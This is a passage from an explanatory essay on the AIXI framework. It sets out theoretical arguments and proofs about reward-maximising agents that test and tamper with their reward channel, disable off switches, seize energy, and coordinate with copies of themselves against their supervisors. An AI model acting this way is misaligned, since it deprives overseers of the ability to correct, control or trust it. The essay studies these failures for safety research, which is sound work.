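
That example supports the claim that a capable agent will investigate where reward comes from, but it gives weaker support to the claim that reward is the agent's goal. A person can work out a game's scoring rules and still not want points won by cheating. AIXI is designed to maximize reward, but a trained system might understand how its reward is produced without wanting it.

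Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates the second assumption by being pessimistic about untried actions. A short horizon can violate the fourth, because a test then takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Without such precautions, he expects the agent to have tests available that sacrifice little reward. To rule this out, designers would have to show that no such test exists among the agent's possible plans, which would be hard if the agent is more inventive than they are.

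For each of the second, third and fourth assumptions, he also gave about a 10% chance that it would fail in at least 70 to 80% of very advanced agents whose developers had not deliberately tried to avoid it. He described these figures as deliberately optimistic. They are his own judgement and don't come from data.

### Whether a simplicity prior favours the intended hypothesis

Rewards do not change the ratio between the hypotheses' weights, so a prior that strongly favoured the intended hypothesis would prevent the test. Under AIXI's prior, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. In the worked example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 runs the test if the signal hypothesis is at most four bits longer than the intended one. Making the agent ten times as patient, with a discount factor of 0.999, raises this limit by only about three bits, to seven.

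A modest difference in length could therefore decide whether the agent tests the hypotheses. In the interview, Cohen mentions an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than another, a difference of about 30 bits. If he had in mind an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, a test would clearly be pointless. In the worked example, with one step per second, a test would be worthwhile at those odds only if a reward a century away counted for nearly half as much as a reward now.

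Which description is shorter depends on the task. Cohen expects an agent that has only ever seen chessboards to strongly favor the intended hypothesis, because "The world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is much shorter than a description of the Earth, a computer that simulates chess on it, and a memory cell that records who has won. An agent biased toward the intended hypothesis would never look for rewards outside the game.

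An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway. Once its hypotheses include them, the signal hypothesis needs only a little extra code to specify which of them the reward comes from. It might even be shorter than the intended hypothesis, though nobody has measured the two lengths. A program that generates AIXI's percepts has to specify where in the simulated world the agent's observations come from, and it could take the reward from the same place. Under the intended hypothesis, the program also has to locate something like a clean floor or a satisfied supervisor in the simulation.

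The universal prior doesn't settle the question in general either. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and changing the language can lengthen one hypothesis relative to another by a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians usually ignore this constant because enough data will overcome it. Here the data can't distinguish the two hypotheses until the agent runs a test, so a constant of ten bits could determine whether the agent ever runs one.

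Developers could try to keep their agents in worlds as simple as a chessboard, and some useful problems fit into small worlds. Cohen's essay mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But in both cases a person first had to notice that solving the small problem would be useful in the larger world. Cohen expects a very advanced agent to be better than people at finding such problems, which would give developers a reason to let it work in the real world directly. He also argues that an agent that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic about other things too, and therefore less capable.

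Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) tried to design a more favourable prior. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the rewards it gets before the door opens. They wanted it to believe that nothing it caused outside could affect those rewards. The prior therefore penalises hypotheses for the memory they use while the door is shut. A hypothesis in which reward depends on outside events needs memory to represent those events as they happen, while one confined to the room can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens.

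They proved that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle permanently on hypotheses of the confined kind. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the unwanted kind takes more memory than the truth. As preliminary evidence, they found the smallest neural network with above-median performance on each of ten simulated control tasks. The networks' widest layers had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables.

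The fourfold gap between two tasks of the same size suggests that a network's memory use depends on much besides task size. The assumption also concerns one environment that contains another, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on such cases. Even if the assumption holds, the prior only rules out hypotheses in which reward depends on the agent's effects outside the room. It doesn't make the agent believe that reward depends on a correct answer rather than a convincing one, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be convincing.

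A strong bias towards the intended hypothesis would not guarantee cooperation either. In the box example, an agent convinced of that hypothesis would improve the world by definition, but it might take power to secure the result. If the reward represented how satisfied a particular person was, the agent would have some reason not to seize power, since doing so might leave that person dissatisfied. The agent would leave people able to correct it only as long as this served the goal it had learned.

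### From covering a camera to competing for energy

An agent that tapes a card over a camera does little damage, and people can remove the card. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for human smiles glues a photograph of a smiling person onto its camera. The agent might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

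In The Conversation in October 2022, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent will never stop trying to make it more likely that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk. The agent would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, none would be left for growing food.

The agent would keep adding defences even after its camera was reasonably safe. Suppose more defences would cut the chance of losing all future reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The gain in value is at most 0.0000009. People wouldn't think this justified using the world's energy supply, but AIXI would pursue any increase that didn't require giving up reward.

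Only part of this argument is mathematical. Bayes' rule guarantees that the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities stays fixed while they make the same predictions, and the value of a test follows from the numbers put into it. But nobody has proved that an agent could take over the world's energy supply or that it would gain by trying. The assumption that an agent can probably achieve whatever theory doesn't rule out is a view about who bears the burden of proof. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent with unlimited computing power and many ways to act. It is much less convincing for an agent that can only make chess moves, and the sealed room is meant to make it false.

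Expansion also carries risks for the agent. When the podcast's hosts asked why it wouldn't rewrite its own code to get the maximum reward, Cohen replied that once things are going extremely well, untried actions become less attractive because they might go wrong. By the same reasoning, an agent that is already almost certain of its reward gains from seizing another power station only if the extra protection outweighs the risk. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion holds only if the protection keeps outweighing the risk until humans have nothing left, which is a stronger claim than that the agent would defend its camera.

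The length of the agent's horizon also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per day, the agent effectively looks only 459 days ahead. Protection against an asteroid that might arrive in a thousand years would add almost nothing to the agent's value, and a slight risk to its reward this week would outweigh it. Cohen and Hutter have in mind an agent that plans for the long term, so distant dangers matter much more to it.

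Cohen argues that other AI systems could not be relied on to restrain such an agent if they are also advanced reward-seekers, because the same argument applies to them. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This objection does not apply to systems that pursue something other than reward, such as those that only imitate people, which Cohen regards as safe.

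## What AIXI is proved to learn and where the proofs stop

Whether AIXI tests its reward channel depends on how much reward it expects from the test compared with honest work. Experience eventually corrects its expectations about honest work, because it keeps seeing the results, but its expectations about a test it never runs may stay wrong forever.

### What experience corrects

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general form of the positive result. In any computable environment, the value that the agent expects from its policy approaches the policy's true value for as long as the agent follows it:

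V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0 with probability 1

Here V is the value, π the policy, ξ the agent's mixture and μ the true environment. This property is known as on-policy convergence.

It holds because the true environment has some weight from the start. In a world without randomness, that weight at least doubles whenever the mixture gives the actual next percept a probability of one half or less. A weight of 2^(−100) can double only 100 times before it reaches 1, so the mixture can give the actual percept such a low probability at most 100 times.

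As with AIXI's forecasts, the guarantee doesn't extend to actions it never takes, so it may never discover that another policy would earn more.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would still do as well as possible on average in the long run. This standard, weak asymptotic optimality, allows an agent to make mistakes forever if they become rare enough that its average loss shrinks to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets even this standard in every computable environment.

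Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the problem with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action never giving a reward and 25% to it giving one already. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once and going back to the first if it gives 0 is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. The agent therefore tries it, since always taking the first action is worth only 0.5.

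Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that this action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. A failure at step 9 would have had the same effect. If the action starts to give a reward at step 1,000, the agent keeps getting 0.5 a step when it could get 1.

Orseau's proof works for every universal prior. In Leike's presentation, one action in the true environment gives a reward of 0.5, and the other leads into a corridor so long that any rewards beyond it hardly count. Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. By on-policy convergence, the value it expected on entering would approach the true value, which is close to 0. But the true environment is deterministic, so AIXI never gives it less than its initial weight, and a policy with value 0.5 is always available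 in that environment. The value AIXI expects therefore can't fall below half of that weight. This contradiction means that AIXI must eventually stop entering the corridor.

A second environment could match the first up to that point and afterwards give a reward of 1 for the other action. AIXI would never learn this, and its value would stay 0.5 below the best available. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

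The same effect could keep AIXI from tampering with its reward channel. If AIXI settles on honest work before it ever tests the channel, it may keep working even if tampering would yield more reward. This depends on AIXI's ignorance, since it would prefer to tamper if it knew about the higher reward.

### The dogmatic prior

In these examples, AIXI gathers some evidence before it stops exploring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a bad prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can prevent exploration from the first step.

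To build one, choose any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. Then define a punishing world. While the agent does nothing, this world behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture predicts. Once the agent does anything else, it gives zero reward forever. Put 95% of the weight on the punishing world and share the other 5% among all computable environments in the usual proportions:

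new mixture = 0.95 × punishing world + 0.05 × ordinary mixture

The result still counts as a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

Suppose that doing nothing really brings a reward of 0.2 per step and that useful work would bring 0.8. While AIXI does nothing, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 95% and 5%. If AIXI did something else, it would expect 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the others:

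value of leaving the policy ≤ 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

AIXI has learned to expect a value of about 0.2 from doing nothing, so it keeps doing nothing. A single useful action would disprove the hypothesis that it is in the punishing world, but AIXI has no reason to take one unless that expected value drops to 0.05 or lower.

Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy and any threshold above zero. When guessing the next bit of a sequence, for example, AIXI might follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although coin flips would get half right. They also found a prior under which an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps expects its actions to make no difference to what it perceives in that time, so every policy is optimal under that prior.

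### Why the programming language matters

For pure prediction, the choice of programming language behind the universal prior matters little in the long run, because changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors. Mathematicians call this an invariance theorem. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge as data accumulate.

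No such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, because it would have to limit how much the choice of language can affect AIXI's performance. Given one computable policy that earns a lot of reward and another that earns little, there is a language in which AIXI follows the first and a language in which it follows the second, and the difference in reward need not shrink with time. The dogmatic prior amounts to a change of language that, with a threshold of 5%, makes ordinary programs at most five bits longer. A predictor would recover from this change after a few extra errors, because it sees what happens next no matter what it predicted. AIXI may not recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

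Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural choices, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how likely they are to simulate one another, but found that the stable ranking he wanted doesn't exist. We could instead require short translators to and from some reference language, but then we would have to choose the reference language.

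A prior might also give too much weight to a harmful hypothesis that nobody included on purpose. Researchers call a hypothesis malign if it fits everything the agent has seen but steers the agent through a false prediction about something it hasn't tried. The false prediction can be that an action will bring more reward, as well as that it will bring less. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.8, and AIXI gives 85% of its weight to worlds in which disabling its off switch brings a reward of 1 forever. Disabling the switch is then worth at least 0.85, so AIXI does it. AIXI soon learns that the prediction was false, but by then people no longer have a working off switch.

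*The AIXI perspective on AI safety* compares this kind of failure to goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. The two can look similar from the outside, but AIXI's goal is still reward and only its beliefs are wrong.

### Whether designers could use dogma deliberately

One universal prior makes AIXI stick to a cooperative policy, provided the policy is computable and brings enough reward, while another makes it stick to a harmful one. AIXI's decision rule therefore guarantees neither cooperation nor reward hacking across all universal priors, and designers might hope to pick a prior that leads to cooperation.

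To do so, they would have to write the cooperative policy as a program, and if they could do that, they could run the program without AIXI. AIXI would add the ability to abandon the policy when the expected reward gets very low. This could happen at the worst moment, when people are withholding reward to correct the agent.

The dogma would also be fragile. A hardware fault might make the agent depart from the policy once. If the agent then received anything except the blank observation and zero reward that the punishing world predicts, that world's weight would drop to zero, and the designers would be left with an ordinary AIXI.

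A more modest plan would be to punish only tampering. Suppose AIXI assigns weight q to a world that is normal until the agent tampers with its reward channel, and then gives zero reward forever. Tampering is then worth at most 1 − q, so if honest work is worth 0.8, any q above 0.2 deters the agent. Honest rewards would not weaken this deterrent, because they cannot distinguish the punishing world from an otherwise identical world without the punishment.

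This plan requires a program that recognises tampering from the agent's actions and percepts, though not a complete cooperative policy. AIXI would have no reason to avoid any method of tampering that the program failed to recognise. Majha and colleagues found six places where tampering could occur even in their simple diagrams, and a human supervisor adds many more.

Ebtekar and Cohen try to avoid listing what is forbidden. Their agent considers a very low reward possible, although the true environment never gives one. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything unprecedented and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor when the reward it expects falls too far.

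### What thorough exploration costs

Designers could instead make the agent explore until its prior no longer matters. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold shrinks over time. Both can achieve weak asymptotic optimality.

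Strong asymptotic optimality is harder to achieve because it requires the gap itself to vanish, not only its average. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can achieve it in all computable environments if its discounting follows a computable rule. Their proof uses a world in which one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0. To be optimal there, the agent must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row. But in another world, taking that action enough times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and the agent never finds it.

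This result does not apply to agents that explore at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded.

A year later, in the paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues proved the "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan of finite length in that situation infinitely often, including harmful plans.

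To see why, suppose the agent tried some plan ten times and then gave it up for good. Some computable world matches the real one until the agent tries the plan an eleventh time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Without that eleventh try, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart. Since it has to become optimal in both, it must try again, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth try.

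If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. It avoids destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer harm itself. They prove that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and not testing it even though it bothered him that he could never find out.

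The theorem covers any event the agent could bring about, so it also applies to reward tampering. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps getting opportunities to tamper, it will eventually take one, whatever its prior. If tampering is the best policy available, the agent must come arbitrarily close to matching the value of that policy. People can prevent this only by removing the opportunities, and the agent will also test the defences they use to do so.

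The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, so it does not cover worlds where tampering works perfectly. This exception matters little, because Cohen and colleagues note that all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even in such worlds.

Thorough exploration is much less dangerous where mistakes can be undone. Leike proved that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step shrinks to zero compared with following the best policy from the start. But if a supervisor can permanently lose control of the agent, some mistakes can't be undone, and the proof doesn't apply.

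AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so these results don't show that it must try everything. Cohen and colleagues think their result makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable. But Ebtekar and Cohen point out that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

### Which outcomes remain possible

If honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step and successful tampering yields 0.99, the theorems allow very different futures, depending on the agent's prior and how it explores.

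| Agent | Possible long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| AIXI that gives enough weight to tampering paying off | Tests the reward channel, then keeps tampering |
| AIXI that gives more than 20% weight to permanent punishment for tampering | Works honestly, if nothing else looks better |
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior for doing nothing | Stays idle, if idleness pays more than the threshold |
| AIXI that gives 85% weight to a false promise about its off switch | Disables the switch, then learns that the promise was false |
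| Strongly asymptotically optimal agent | Eventually tampers, unless it is destroyed or loses the opportunity first |

Nobody has proved which row describes AIXI with a natural prior, partly because nobody has defined a natural prior. Some of these outcomes would be easier to disturb than others. An agent that earns 0.8 from honest work could still gain up to 0.2 by doing something else, and it might stop doing honest work if a hypothesis predicts such a gain.

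If tampering brought a reward of 1 at every step, there would be no such gap. On-policy convergence implies that an AIXI that kept tampering would come to expect a value of almost 1, whatever universal prior it started with. Since no policy can have a value above 1, the gain it could expect from returning to honest work would shrink towards zero.

Designers could make honest work just as stable by giving it the maximum reward at every step. Cohen and colleagues observe that an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, which would basically freeze its policy. The designers would then have to be satisfied with that policy, because a reward that never changes gives the agent no way to learn that it has made a mistake.

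## When universal agents cooperate with one another

AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the true environment is computable, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not, because no program can compute what the second agent will do. AIXI gives that environment zero weight at the start, and Bayes' rule can never raise a weight of zero, so the guarantee of on-policy convergence does not apply. AIXI might still predict the second agent fairly well by treating it as a computable approximation, but no theorem guarantees this.

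Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth. An agent meets it if its starting beliefs give some weight to the world it is really in, including the other agents there. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the players of a repeated game meet this condition and each plays its best response to its own beliefs, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

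### Why adding the other agent is not enough

The prisoner's dilemma shows how hard the condition is to meet. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or betray the other (defect). If both cooperate, each gets a reward of 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that works for the repeated game. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. An agent that expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This best response is also in the set, so two such agents can predict each other.

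If the set also includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to this larger set lies outside it. Adding that response to the set doesn't help, because the other agent then has a new strategy to consider, which changes its own best response, and so on. A solution needs a set that already contains the best responses to itself.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

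Leike and colleagues built such a set with a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and others had introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Will this program output 1 with probability above p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

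Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability of outputting 1 is exactly the threshold p in the question, which here is 1/2. It flips a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer contradicts the facts.

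If AIXI's hypotheses include every program that can consult the oracle, some of them describe worlds with other agents of the same kind. Leike and colleagues proved that the resulting set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also proved that an algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually stop changing, although nobody can tell when they have.

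The 2016 paper focused on games whose rules the players have to learn. In such games, a Bayesian agent can get stuck on a poor policy even with a grain of truth, for the same reason that AIXI can stop exploring too early. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove such a solution.

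Two agents that learn to predict each other perfectly may still settle on always defecting, which Leike notes is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance. If they play only one round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans its own actions but never predicts them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that also predicted its own actions could learn that it doesn't follow its plans there.

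Elliot Catt and colleagues designed a self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It keeps one set of weights on possible environments and another on the policies it might be running. At each step it chooses the action that would be best if its later actions followed its prediction of itself. Catt and colleagues proved that it comes to act like AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is among those it considers. They gave no example of a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using a reflective oracle.

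Another of their assumptions is harder to justify. In an example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent on an island wants to reach a second island and could easily swim there, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once in the water. If staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0, the agent jumps in only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim. If it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum. Catt and colleagues in effect assumed that such cases don't arise, and conjectured that reasonable sets of hypotheses would satisfy the assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture: for some choice of programming language, Self-AIXI never learns to act optimally in a certain computable environment. Wyeth proposed a simpler condition, that the agent is confident enough in its own future choices, but has since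 marked the proof as broken.

Joint AIXI uses a single set of weights for actions and percepts together, and an adversary that picks the agent's actions can mislead its predictions. It also faces the grain of truth problem, because its own choices are not computable and so are not among its hypotheses. Wyeth explains that a reflective oracle solves this problem too.

### When a choice is evidence

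A team at Google combined these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Its agents assign weights to universes, which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agents update these weights by Bayes' rule after each action they take and each percept they receive. When an agent cooperates, universes in which it was likely to cooperate gain weight. In some of those universes the other player runs the same program, so the agent also becomes more confident that the other player will cooperate.

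The agent evaluates each option by what it would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that option. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead evaluates an action only by what it causes. The two theories recommend different moves in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself and neither can see or affect the other's move.

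Suppose the agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p. Its expected rewards are

cooperate: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so the agent compares a reward of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. The threshold depends on the rewards, and is 75% with the values the Google team used (3, 2, 1 and 0).

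A causal reasoner assumes that its own choice cannot change the probability q that the other player cooperates. Its expected payoff is then 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting, so defecting is always better by at least 1. Two causal reasoners therefore get 1 each, while two evidential reasoners who know they are copies get 3 each. A defender of causal reasoning can answer that, because its twin cooperated, each evidential player would have got 5 by defecting. The Google team replies that an agent inside the universe does not intervene on it from outside, so it should not ignore what its choice reveals about similar agents.

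### Learning that the other player is a copy

The agents need not know in advance that they are alike. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 10% probability to its opponent being a copy of itself and 90% to its opponent tossing a coin each round. The agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to build a reputation. If the opponent is in fact a copy, it makes the same move as the agent every round, and each match doubles the agent's odds that it is facing a copy.

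| Matching rounds so far | Probability of a copy | Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | 1.65 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 1.96 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 2.21 | 2.06 |

Both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on.

Agents can easily rule out a player who chooses at random, but a player who always defects fits the early rounds as well as a copy does. The Google team analyzed a version of the game that allows for such players. If an independent player has a probability m of answering defection with defection forever, the agents start cooperating only if their initial belief in a copy exceeds m / (1 + m), which is about 17% when m is 20%. Below this threshold, they defect forever and never see evidence that they could have done better.

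The universal prior favors shorter programs, which gives some reason to expect agents that use it to start with a strong belief in copies of themselves. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, while a program that runs the same agent twice takes only slightly more than 1,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the universal prior links agents to their environments in this way whatever the programming language, and that some of the links are arbitrarily strong. However, the proof relies on specially constructed pairs, so it doesn't show how strongly the prior would link two agents that somebody might build.

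Even an agent that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment can come to cooperate by mistake. If it doesn't know the rules of the game, it may consider the possibility that its environment copies its moves. After enough rounds in which the players' moves match, it cooperates because it thinks this causes the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, but it predicts everything that happens. Wyeth similarly finds that, with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs give each history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them acts only as an initial bias.

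### What the convergence theorem covers

The Google team's main theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the players see one another's moves and know their own rewards. Each player must have a grain of truth and give every possible finite history a nonzero probability, because it cannot work out what an action would reveal if it considers that action impossible. Under these conditions, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its choices reveal, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

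Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma meets this definition of equilibrium. Mutual defection also meets it if the agents think they are unlikely to be facing a copy of themselves, because the players' beliefs have to be right only about the moves they actually make. If all players share the same beliefs, their play approaches a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which they also agree on what a different choice would have revealed.

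The result becomes much weaker when the agents have private observations and must learn what brings reward. For any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is another form of the dogmatic prior, and treating actions as evidence can make it worse. An agent might never deviate from its usual policy because it believes that deviating would itself show that it lives in a universe with little reward.

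The theorem also requires agents that have a grain of truth. The team constructed such agents in two ways, one with reflective oracles and one with a new oracle that answers questions about a single universal prediction. In both, all the agents must consult the same oracle, which in effect settles their predictions of one another in advance. The new oracle also requires them to share a prior. The team expects practical approximations to lack a grain of truth and leaves open how well the benefits would hold without one.

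### Whether people are similar enough

The Google team says agents might be similar because they have a common origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they arrived at the same solution to a similar problem. Neither reason applies well to AIXI and a human supervisor, because people did not come from AIXI's program and don't choose by weighing every computable environment.

A trustworthy supervisor is not enough either. Let a be the probability that the person cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that the person cooperates if the agent defects. With the rewards used above, the agent cooperates if

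3a > 1 + 4b

If a person cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, the agent's expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. For the agent to cooperate with a person who still cooperates 90% of the time when it does, that person would have to cooperate less than 42.5% of the time when it defects. General goodwill doesn't make a person's choice depend on the agent's in this way.

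Better knowledge of people could further weaken the link between an agent's choice and theirs. If the agent can already tell from other evidence what someone will do, its own choice adds no information, and defecting gives it more reward whichever way the person chooses. Wyeth thinks reflective oracles are a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. Under that model, a powerful agent could predict people accurately, but this wouldn't make their choices depend on its own.

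People can create the dependence by ordinary means, such as watching what the agent does and withholding reward when it misbehaves. Even a causal reasoner would respond to that. But an agent that can take over the reward channel can also stop people from withholding its reward.

### Tampering together

Evidential agents still maximise their own reward, so they have the same reason to tamper as AIXI does. Being similar to other agents may even help them tamper. Suppose two agents each earn 0.8 per step from honest work. If both tamper at the same moment, each gets 1 per step from then on, but an agent that tries alone is caught and gets 0. Ignoring preparation time, if an agent expects the other to match its choice with probability p, its expected reward from tampering is p per step. It therefore tampers if p is above 0.8, and certainly if it knows the other is a copy.

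A causal reasoner that gave its partner only a 10% chance of tampering would keep working, since an attempt would have an expected reward of 0.1. The evidential agent can coordinate with its copy without communication or agreement, because its own decision to tamper is evidence that the copy will do the same. This makes it riskier to rely on one copy of a reward-seeking system to guard another. Similarity would discourage tampering if the agents' attempts interfered with each other, for example if each had to seize the same computer, but the agents would then be cooperating with each other rather than with their supervisors.

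In the original prisoner's dilemma story, the prisoners cooperate by staying silent, and the police lose their case. Similar reward-seeking agents could likewise cooperate at the expense of the people who supervise them. The agents would count a loss to their supervisors as their own only if they had a different goal, such as the one that human and machine share in an assistance game.

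## Whether richer human feedback removes the problem

An agent would count people's losses as its own if it wanted what they want and treated reward only as evidence of what that is. The commenter who objected to AIXI Labs' launch announcement argues that advanced AI has to solve the problem of building such an agent, while AIXI solves a different problem, in which the agent only has to collect reward and never has to interpret it. The commenter is therefore not surprised that no schedule of rewards can make AIXI do what people intend.

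The objection also applies to the magic box that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagined. The commenter argues that even a perfect judge of the world makes no difference if the learner ignores what the judgements are meant to convey. The commenter thinks maximising reward is fine for a program that plays a video game and is too weak to cheat, but that an assistance game is the right model for anything harder.

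### Sharing a goal that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) traces the idea to two earlier models, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, from 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person also wants the machine to learn and may act to teach it.

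A household robot might be 60% sure its owner wants a clean floor and 40% sure she wants a quiet house. Vacuuming serves the first goal and staying still serves the second. The right choice is worth 1 per step to both of them, and the wrong choice is worth 0. If the robot acts on its best guess, it expects 0.6 per step. It could instead spend one step, worth 0, waiting for her verdict and then follow it. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting gives a discounted average of 0.99 per step if her verdicts are always right, and about 0.79 if they are right 80% of the time.

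The robot could also forge the verdict, but it would waste a step and learn nothing about the owner. An AIXI that received the verdict as its reward would get 1 per step from the same forgery. So the robot has a reason that AIXI lacks to keep the channel accurate and to accept correction.

That reason weakens as the robot becomes sure of the goal. Suppose it is 99% confident that the owner wants a clean floor, and she tells it to be quiet. If her instructions are right 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the robot is still 96% confident that she wants a clean floor, so it keeps vacuuming.

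Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same idea to reward functions that engineers write. Their engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. A robot that took the function literally might later drive straight through some. Their robot instead assumes that Alice picked a function that works well where she tested it:

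P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

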